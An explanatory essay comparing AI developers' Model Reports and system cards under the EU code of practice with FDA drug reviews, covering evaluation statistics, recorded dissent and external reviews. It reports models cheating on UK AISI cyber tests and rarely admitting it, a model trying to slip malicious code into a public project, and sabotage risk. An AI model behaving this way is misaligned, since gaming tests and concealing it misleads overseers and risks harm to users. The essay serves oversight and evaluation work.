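| 7.3 | Risks and safeguards | Give risk estimates, all relevant test results and the methods behind them; describe safeguards, their limitations and security; outline plans for the next six months |
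| 7.4 | Outside reports | Supply available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or justify the lack of an outside evaluation |
| 7.5 | Wider changes | Report anything about the model that changes the risks more generally, such as a much cheaper training method |
| 7.6 | Updates | Revise the report when its justification weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
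| 7.7 | Delivery | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unless the office accepts a short delay |

Measure 7.2, the one to read first, requires a developer to name events that would undo its conclusion that a model's risk is acceptable. For example, a developer that considers a model's biology risk acceptable because its filters block nearly all dangerous requests might name the spread of a jailbreak that reliably gets past them. If a named event then happened, the developer would have to update the report.

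This requirement is relevant to the objection that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 didn't make clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion about biology. Anthropic has signed the code, so if it offers the model in the EU, its Model Report may give that score, but the public can't check whether it does.

Measure 7.3 covers at least four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behavior. A signatory therefore can't drop one of these by leaving it out of its own framework, though California's law may allow that. The signatory must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but its Model Report can give every estimate as a word, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

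The developer must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection keeps the developer from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaved in 1% of its runs, five random samples would include no misbehavior about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a conclusion depends on rare behavior.

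Under Measure 7.6, reasons to update a Model Report include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. In UK AISI tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which looks like a near miss because a human maintainer stopped it. If Mythos 5 was on the EU market by then, Anthropic had good reason to reconsider its Model Report. Each update needs a changelog with reasons, which would be very useful to outsiders if they could see it.

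### When developers must use outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The code allows two exceptions.

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm, its benchmark scores must be no more than slightly higher, and there must be no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

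2. The developer can't find a qualified evaluator, despite an early search such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A model that qualifies for the first exception needs no outside test or public summary and, if it qualifies for every systemic risk, no six-monthly update. The developer decides whether the model qualifies, but must justify the decision in the Model Report. A reference model must have been through the full assessment unless it went on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think an older model's risks unacceptable. The exemption for older models is a limited loophole, because the newest frontier models are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025.

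The second exception would be hard for a large developer to use in cybersecurity or biology, where UK AISI and SecureBio already test models. The exception is more plausible for harmful manipulation, because methods for testing manipulation are less mature.

The code's definition of independence excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially or lets the developer control their conclusions. It doesn't mention fees, so a firm with many clients could probably charge for a test and still qualify. Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the developer can attach their report without endorsing it.

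Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, so an evaluator's website may be a better source than the developer's publications.

### Who reads the report

The full report goes to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team. A year earlier, the chairs had recommended 100 for that team. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of outside experts.

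The AI Office usually deals with developers by talking to them. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice, and the Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. A dialogue may well improve a developer's safeguards, but it need not leave a public record of what the office thought was wrong.

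The office's first known use of its new powers followed the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had judged the companies' voluntarily submitted documents to be insufficient. The office sent both companies requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), published on 6 December, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

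Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the act exempts research. The code is broader, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code is a voluntary way to comply with the act, so it is unclear whether the Commission could punish a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the law.

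### Looking for a public summary

Signatories must publish a summarized Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. A summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

Web searches in December 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI found no document labeled as a summary of a Model Report made under the code. The searches didn't cover Amazon, Microsoft or xAI, so such a document may exist.

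Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a page headed "Model Report" (Anthropic, 2026) with short summaries of each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards, which is roughly what the code requires a summary to contain. But Anthropic introduces the page as quick access to essential information about its models, and the heading alone doesn't show that the summaries match what the AI Office received. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 also links to the system card, which is a better source for the evidence.

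OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety framework that the company keeps under the code. It describes OpenAI's general rules and gives no results for any model. For results, OpenAI refers to a Model Report, which it says is called a transparency report under California's law. It also says it publishes details in system cards. Treating the two reports as one is confusing because California requires developers to publish the transparency report, while the EU mostly doesn't require them to publish the Model Report.

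Comparing OpenAI's summary with the code is a useful exercise, because some of its commitments are looser.

| Subject | The code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Six-monthly update | Unnecessary if the model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances of use have not changed | Unnecessary if its capabilities have not "materially" changed |
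| Harmful manipulation | Measurable risk levels required | Approach still "exploratory", with no levels listed |

The differences don't prove that OpenAI breaks the code, because the full framework may be stricter and only the AI Office has it. The third difference is the most serious. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. That may be true, but manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the code lets developers omit risk levels only for other risks.

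For now, the system card is usually the best public substitute for a Model Report. OpenAI's help page on the AI Act also directs readers to its system cards. Readers can check a card for the items in the table of measures above, especially the conditions that would overturn the developer's conclusion and the reasons for any missing outside evaluation.

### Comparison with a drug application

The full Model Report resembles the application that a drug sponsor sends to the FDA. In both cases, the company that wants to sell the product writes the document, and the regulator reads it in confidence. The AI Office starts with less evidence than the FDA because it gets test results and a few samples, while the FDA gets the data from the sponsor's trials. But the AI Office can ask for more, and according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also commission independent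 evaluations with access to a model's source code.

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug before the sponsor can sell it, while the AI Office may get a Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. The AI Office's power over recalls matters, but it applies after people have started using the model.

The biggest gap for a reader is the lack of a published review. The code doesn't require the AI Office to publish its assessment of a Model Report. The European Commission's announcement of the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes channels for complaints and whistleblowers but doesn't mention publishing these assessments. Stanciuc's report from December doesn't mention it either. If the AI Office decided that a developer's reasons for release were weak and persuaded the developer to add a safeguard, the public might see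 the safeguard but not the criticism. An FDA reviewer's criticism of an approved drug would normally appear in the action package.

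## Checking the statistics

FDA statisticians recalculate a drug's results from individual patient records. Readers of AI reports usually can't do that, but they can still check how much a score proves.

### What an FDA statistician does

The sponsor gives the statistical reviewer data on each patient and a statistical analysis plan. The plan specifies the main outcome, the test the sponsor will use on it and how the sponsor will handle missing results. The sponsor should fix the plan before seeing the results, because researchers who can choose among many analyses afterwards will often find one that looks good. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) gives the example of an early trial with a 10% chance of making a useless drug look effective. If the researchers can also pick the best-looking subgroup, using three ways of dividing the patients, the chance rises to 33%.

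The reviewer reruns the sponsor's main analysis on the patient data and compares the method with the analysis plan. If the result holds up, the reviewer looks for weaknesses in it. Some patients drop out of every large trial, so the reviewer repeats the analysis with less favorable assumptions about how they would have done. Sponsors usually test several doses and outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one will appear to succeed by chance, so the reviewer checks that the plan accounted for this. An average benefit may also come from only some of the patients, so the reviewer looks separately at groups defined by age, region, genes or stage of disease.

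### The aducanumab trials

All of these checks mattered in the review of aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in patients' brains. In its summary review, the FDA (2021) describes two trials of identical design, 301 and 302. In each trial, Biogen randomly assigned about 1,650 patients with early-stage disease to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks in a score for thinking and daily functioning. The score runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means worse dementia.

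Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. That analysis pooled the two trials, assuming the drug worked about equally well in both. But patients had kept coming in for assessments in the meantime, and with the extra data one trial turned out positive. The FDA and Biogen later agreed that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile.

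| | Trial 301 | Trial 302 |
|---|---|---|
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.03 points worse (p = 0.83) | 0.39 points better (p = 0.012) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.33 worse to 0.26 better | 0.09 to 0.69 better |
| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.18 points better (p = 0.23) | 0.26 points better (p = 0.09) |
| High-dose patients with a score at week 78 | 295 of 555 | 299 of 547 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of studies.

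Because the trials stopped early, only a little over half of the high-dose patients had a final score. Biogen's planned method assumed, roughly, that patients without a score would have done about as well as similar patients with one. The main result of trial 302 held under other assumptions. It also held when the analysis covered only the 953 patients who had time to finish, although p rose to 0.037. A secondary result, on a short test of mental ability, was less robust. The high dose had barely reached significance (p = 0.049), and p rose to 0.10 when the analysis left out data recorded after events that could distort the comparison.

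### The statistician's objections

Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, recommended against approving aducanumab, and three supervisors in the FDA's biostatistics office agreed. Massie accepted as valid only the analyses fixed in advance. Those analyses showed that one of two identical trials had succeeded and the other had failed. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*, the briefing document for the advisory committee had already included the statistical reviewers' call for a new trial.

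Biogen and other FDA reviewers had looked for reasons why trial 301 failed. Its high-dose group happened to include more patients who declined unusually fast, and some of its patients had received less of the drug. Those who received more did about as well as similar patients in trial 302. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Emerson also warns against comparing patients by what happened to them after randomization, because patients who received every high dose may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their decline.

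NeurologyLive quotes a related warning from Alexander and colleagues that anyone who picks the better of two trials after seeing both risks choosing it because its data match what people had hoped for.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on setting trial 301 aside. In an average of the two trials, weighted by precision, the high dose is about 0.17 points better than placebo. The 95% interval runs from 0.38 better to 0.04 worse, so it just includes no effect. The plan didn't include this average either, so the result isn't conclusive.

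Massie also objected to how Biogen handled multiple comparisons. If two independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. Biogen's plan limited this risk by testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. In trial 302 the low dose failed on the main outcome, and Massie argued that this ruled out claims about the high dose on the later secondary outcomes. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, replied that the plan kept the risk for the secondary outcomes to at most 10%, or 5% for errors in the drug's favor. Massie conceded that the plan was slightly ambiguous.

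Krudys had the stronger argument in another disagreement with Massie. During the trials, Biogen had raised the high dose for patients with a gene variant called ApoE ε4. Massie suggested that trial 302 had succeeded only because placebo patients did worse after this change. Krudys compared the drug with placebo separately for patients from before and after the change, and found almost the same advantage in both groups (0.35 and 0.38 points).

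Massie and Krudys also disagreed about patients without the variant. Massie thought the drug might do little or nothing for them, since they had received higher doses without responding better. Krudys found that, among patients who had had time to finish the trial, those without the variant declined 19% less on the drug than on placebo, and those with it declined 23% less. The FDA concluded that it could not settle the question with the available data.

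### The vote, the approval and the end of the drug

When the advisory committee met on 6 November 2020, its members repeatedly referred to Massie's review, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The FDA asked them whether it was reasonable to treat trial 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

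The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021, but on different grounds. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision that day in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter to the committee's chair. He wrote that the drug clearly reduced plaques, and that the FDA considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. That was enough for accelerated approval, which the committee had not directly discussed.

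Massie doubted this argument too. Among 329 treated patients in trial 302, the correlation between plaque loss and slower decline was only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists replied that comparisons between individual patients were unreliable here. They relied on a stronger relationship across treatment groups, which they also found in trials of similar drugs.

Emerson recounts that after the drug's approval, several committee members resigned and Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year, then halved the price in December 2021. That month, the European Medicines Agency recommended against approving it. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomized trials. The FDA had required Biogen to run another trial to verify the drug's benefit, but in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would end that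 trial and stop selling the drug.

Anyone can follow the dispute because the FDA put the full statistical review online in June 2021. It is one of six review documents listed by Discoveries in Health Policy (2021). The summary review also repeats Massie's main arguments next to the replies, with enough figures to redo some of the calculations. Many experts considered the FDA's decision wrong, and the package let them say exactly where they thought the agency had made mistakes, although it didn't prevent the decision.

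### Reporting standards for AI tests

STREAM, a voluntary checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is the closest thing AI has to a set of statistical reporting rules. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers how developers report a test and doesn't assess the quality of the test itself.

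Several of the criteria match the questions of an FDA statistician.

| Question in a drug review | What an AI report should give under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Did the sponsor fix the analysis in advance? | The results that would show or rule out a dangerous capability, what would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this beforehand |
| Could chance explain the result? | The number of runs, with a confidence interval or similar measure |
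| Does the result survive other assumptions? | Results under different conditions, such as other tools or safeguards, or a statement that nobody tested them |
| Is the comparison fair? | Who the human participants were, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's |

STREAM also covers elicitation, which has no close equivalent in a drug trial. McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions but scores 63.7% with extra software, more computing resources and the best of five answers. The 95% intervals for the two figures don't overlap. A confidence interval measures only the effect of chance, so it can't show whether the testers gave the model too little help.

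Some of these details could help people misuse a model. The developer can leave those out of the report, show them to an independent body such as UK AISI, and publish a statement from that body.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 STREAM criteria. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one card for at least one test, eight more were only partly met, and seven were not met by any card. No card gave full details of elicitation, an example question or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

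All three cards included a version of the same virology test. Only the Gemini card gave labeled confidence intervals for the results, but it omitted the human expert scores that the other two included.

The o3 card shows why such details matter. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which a model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's creators later ran both models on the harder version they recommend, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

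The audit has limits. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and the developers had published their cards before STREAM existed. However, Reed and colleagues had two people grade most of the tests independently and invited the companies to object, which makes the grades more credible. The cards are now old, but Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's more recent biology tests suggests that developers still don't always say what result would change their conclusions.

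### Three successes in ten attempts

UK AISI's cyber posts meet more of these criteria. UK AISI gives the number of runs and the token limit for each test of Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader can estimate how much chance might have affected the results. Its chart of the 32-step simulated attack also has a shaded band around each model's average, but the band shows the lowest and highest results rather than a confidence interval. More runs usually widen this kind of band, whereas they narrow a confidence interval.

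In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model. With only 10 attempts per version, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the model had become twice as good.

The Wilson method gives a reasonable confidence interval when there are only a few attempts. Let p be the observed success rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The middle of the interval is (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n), and the distance from the middle to each end is z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n). For 3 successes in 10, the middle is 35.6% and the distance is 24.8 points.

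| Model | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test compares the versions' success rates directly. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would determine which of the 20 attempts produced the nine successes, and a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37).

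These 20 attempts are therefore weak evidence either way about whether the newer version is better. Ten attempts per version would usually miss a real improvement from 30% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, the institute would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

Other evidence suggests that the newer version is better. It finished the institute's second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI also found that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the newer one was much better at developing exploits. Many older tests did not show this gap because both models scored close to the maximum.

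Ten attempts can still reveal a large difference. Kimi K3 finished once, while the best American models finished six or seven times. The difference between one and seven gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this comparison is slightly biased against K3 because the American model was chosen as the best of several after the results were in.

If a model does nothing harmful in 20 runs, a reader can rule out a rate of harmful runs above about 14% with 95% confidence, because a model that acted harmfully 14% of the time would have only a 5% chance of 20 clean runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and even a 1% rate could mean frequent harmful acts in a product with millions of users.

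These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. The runs were not independent in UK AISI's August incident, because earlier agents influenced later ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, so the testers probably did not draw out its full ability, which could lie above the whole interval.

UK AISI did a fuller statistical analysis for its May estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing. It recalculated each model's result 1,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and runs to show the uncertainty. It also left out one model at a time, as an FDA reviewer might leave out a group of patients, and its estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all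 of them, a problem that more runs on the same tasks would not fix.

### When one success is enough

Testers could reply that confidence intervals are irrelevant to many capability tests. When the question is whether a model can attack a whole network unaided, one genuine success proves that it can. This reasoning fits UK AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks, which three successes support as well as six would.

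For biology, McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers normally report the highest score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer could do great harm. An attacker can also try again. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate were 11%, the bottom of its interval, ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success.

The reply is right about claims that a model can do something, provided the model didn't cheat in the demonstration. It doesn't help with claims that one model is better than another, that a model can't do something, or that a safeguard holds. System cards depend heavily on the last two kinds of claim, and a developer needs many runs and serious elicitation to support them.

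### Cheating on tests

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat.

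The institute's article shows the rates in a chart, and The Decoder gives them as numbers:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI used another AI model to search the runs for cheating, and checked this monitor against examples people had identified. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates as minimums. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and the institute thinks how a developer trains a model strongly influences how often it cheats.

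These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how many points each model gained. Suppose a hypothetical model passes 60 of 100 runs and tries to cheat in 14, including 10 of those it passed. Its reported score is 60%. If the testers count the ten suspect passes as failures, the score falls to 50%. If they drop all 14 runs instead, the score is 50 out of 86, or 58%. Each method is defensible, so testers should choose one before they see the results and report how much the others would change the score.

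UK AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring, but readers have to trust the institute's account. The institute also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking the model is not a good substitute for reading the transcripts. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, and the institute did not have full access to that reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

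An outside statistician would need the full transcripts to check a score properly, just as an FDA reviewer needs the patient data. The institute's article contains short quotations from the models but doesn't mention giving the full transcripts to anyone else. The five random samples that the EU code requires would help only a little, because if a model tried to cheat as often as GPT-5.4 did, there would be about a 47% chance that none of the five contained an attempt.

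## Looking for recorded disagreement

Readers can follow the argument over aducanumab because the FDA's statistician wrote down his objections and the agency published them. Knowing how the FDA gets its staff to record disagreements helps readers look for similar records in an AI report.

### How dissent enters an FDA file

FDA's *Equal Voice* (2010), a chapter of the drug center's manual last revised in August 2025, tells staff to enter their views and evidence in the administrative file, the official record of a decision, whether or not anyone disagrees. A reviewer can therefore put an objection on file without starting a special procedure.

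The deciding official then writes a memo giving the reasons for the decision, the key issues and how he or she considered any differences of opinion. An official who disagrees with a discipline's reviewers must explain why early enough for them to raise the matter with more senior officials. The center aims for what it calls alignment, meaning that everyone supports the decision, including people who recommended something else.

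Under one rule, each discipline's representatives should work with their managers to make sure their views fit the discipline's policies. This may filter out some dissent, because a reviewer who disagrees with his or her own discipline may first have to win the argument within it.

If informal talks fail, a staff member can appeal by writing a dispute statement that gives the position they disagree with, the change they want and their reasons. They sign and date the statement and put it in the file, and nobody may change or remove it after that. The next manager up decides the appeal in another memo, and the staff member can keep appealing as far as the center director.

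In urgent and serious cases, staff can ask to appeal directly to the director, who appoints someone to set up a small panel. One member comes from a list supplied by the person appealing. If the panel can't agree, its report must include the differing opinions.

Under an agency-wide guide (FDA, 2009), a staff member can make a last appeal to the FDA commissioner. A board chaired by the chief scientist then checks whether the center followed its procedures, considered the relevant evidence and gave the staff member a chance to be heard. The board doesn't have to decide who was right about the science.

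The FDA publishes action packages only for drugs it approves, so a dispute recorded in the administrative file for a drug it rejected may never become public.

### How often FDA reviewers disagree

MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the packages for all 174 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They read the documents most likely to describe a dispute, such as the summary review and the medical review, and searched the rest by keyword. They counted any disagreement among reviewers or leaders about whether to approve the drug, for which patients, or on what terms.

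| Subject of the disagreement | Packages | Share of all 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the subjects below | 42 | 24.1% |
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 | 6.9% |
| Which patients the approval should cover | 10 | 5.7% |
| Terms of approval, such as warnings, further studies or label wording | 35 | 20.1% |

Some packages appear in more than one row. The FDA approved 11 of the 12 drugs in the second row on condition that the sponsor run further studies or manage a known risk. The dissent may have led to some of these conditions, but the study can't show that.

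About 88% of the individual disagreements were between different disciplines or involved the agency's leaders, and the rest were between reviewers in the same discipline. Disagreements between disciplines are easiest to find when each discipline writes its own review. MacGregor and colleagues therefore questioned whether the FDA would keep publishing disagreements after it moved to integrated reviews.

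The study's main limitation is that it could count only recorded disagreements. The true share is probably higher than 24%, because reviewers may settle an argument in a meeting or keep a doubt to themselves. The study also covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out reviewers who wanted to approve a drug that the FDA rejected.

A single AI report that records no disagreement is no cause for suspicion, since three-quarters of the FDA packages recorded none either. A long run of such reports gives more reason for suspicion. If AI reports recorded disagreement as often as FDA packages did, and independently of one another, the chance of finding none would be about 6% in ten reports and about 0.4% in twenty.

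### The eteplirsen dispute

Eteplirsen, sold as Exondys 51, is a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this genetic disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2016 no drug had FDA approval for the disease. Eteplirsen was meant to help about 13% of patients by making their cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin that partly works.

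Sarepta's first trial had only 12 patients. In a later trial, muscle samples from 12 patients showed that dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level after 48 weeks. Everyone at the FDA accepted that the drug had caused the increase. They disagreed about whether an increase that small was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, which is the standard for accelerated approval.

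*Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016) reports that the FDA's review team unanimously wanted to send Sarepta a complete response letter, which would have declined to approve its drug. The statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists and John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, agreed. Ellis Unger's office would normally have made the decision, but Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, approved the drug.

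Woodcock argued that published studies of dystrophin levels were too unreliable to set a minimum, and that even small amounts could matter. She said the FDA was supposed to accept more uncertainty under accelerated approval, and that patients would be harmed if it rejected a drug that worked. Unger replied that nobody had linked a dystrophin increase of about three parts in a thousand to any benefit. He also thought the dose was probably too low, and that approval would give families false hope and weaken the standard for later drugs.

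Unger appealed on 18 July 2016. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the drug center's own panel because neither thought it would change her mind, so the case went straight to the agency's board. The board interviewed both of them, the center's ombudsman and a member of the review team who asked to remain anonymous.

Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist and chair of the board, reported its findings to the commissioner, Robert Califf, in a memo titled *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). The board found that Unger had an adequate chance to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence, so it didn't recommend sending the decision back to her.

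The same memo strongly criticizes how Woodcock reached the decision. She told the board she had been leaning toward approval as early as 2014. On 4 May 2016, nine days after an advisory committee narrowly voted against accelerated approval, she told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug, though she had not yet seen their draft reviews. When she later sent them a draft of her own memo, most didn't comment. The anonymous team member knew the scientific literature Woodcock relied on very well but thought it was too late to influence her.

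Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Because the file records this reason, a reader who thinks a company's finances have no place in a medical decision can object to it.

Borio added a personal view that the data did not support approval. The board pointed out that only Woodcock, the other party to the dispute, had given Unger's arguments a formal scientific review. It urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it.

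Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment and authority in his decision of 16 September. He wrote that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports that he later said a political appointee should not be making decisions about individual products.

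Unger kept objecting until the end. BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug* quotes a note to Califf in which he asked that the regulatory record show "no scientific basis" for concluding that a benefit was reasonably likely. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and released Califf's decision the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. The published summary review includes Borio's memo and Unger's appeal.

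Later evidence hasn't clearly settled who was right. *Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a critical review of the disease's treatments, estimates from follow-up studies that drugs of this type preserve walking for about 1.5 to 1.8 years, less than steroids alone. It also reports that the European regulator has mostly refused them. *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* describes a larger trial in which patients on eteplirsen declined more slowly than untreated patients, but the comparison group came from outside the trial.

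The file didn't prevent an approval that most of the reviewers opposed, but it showed outsiders what the two sides agreed on, where they disagreed and who overruled whom. They couldn't have learned this from the approval letter alone.

### Searching the AI reports

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish internal disagreements. None of the best-known findings in the 2026 system cards, transparency reports or institute reports comes from a named employee who opposed a release or disputed a conclusion. A 300-page system card could still contain a dissent that is easy to miss, so it's worth searching for words such as "disagree", "dissent" and "reviewer". There is less to oppose in the institutes' reports because they don't recommend for or against release.

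A report can express uncertainty without recording dissent. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 had, with some uncertainty, not reached its higher biology threshold, but this doesn't show whether anyone at the company argued that the model had reached it.

The closest equivalents to an FDA dissent are separate reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that a particular kind of risk is low, in more detail than a system card usually gives.

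### The reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage risk is the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two reviews came out with the report, one internal and one by the independent evaluator METR. According to the report, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review.

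Anthropic asked for both reviews as a trial of a possible future accountability process (Anthropic, 2025). The company states that no decision under its safety policy depended on the report at the time. The reviewers were therefore not deciding whether Anthropic could release a model, and the main model in question, Claude Opus 4, was already on sale.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the people behind the report, says that the internal team had the same information as the report's writers and that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) details METR's side of the process. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and some internal test data. It also had Anthropic confirm or deny a list of assumptions about the model, but could not publish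 the answers.

METR wanted to check those answers with employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and noticed no major inconsistencies. It learned more from its follow-up questions about a training practice that might teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic had first said that the practice had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that this might be wrong and revised the report.

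Both reviews agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. METR lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. It defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. That probably made the report better, but readers can't see the full original list.

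Bowman and colleagues say that they don't endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that they published their report without waiting for everyone to agree. Readers can therefore compare the report with two critiques written by other people, which is rare in AI.

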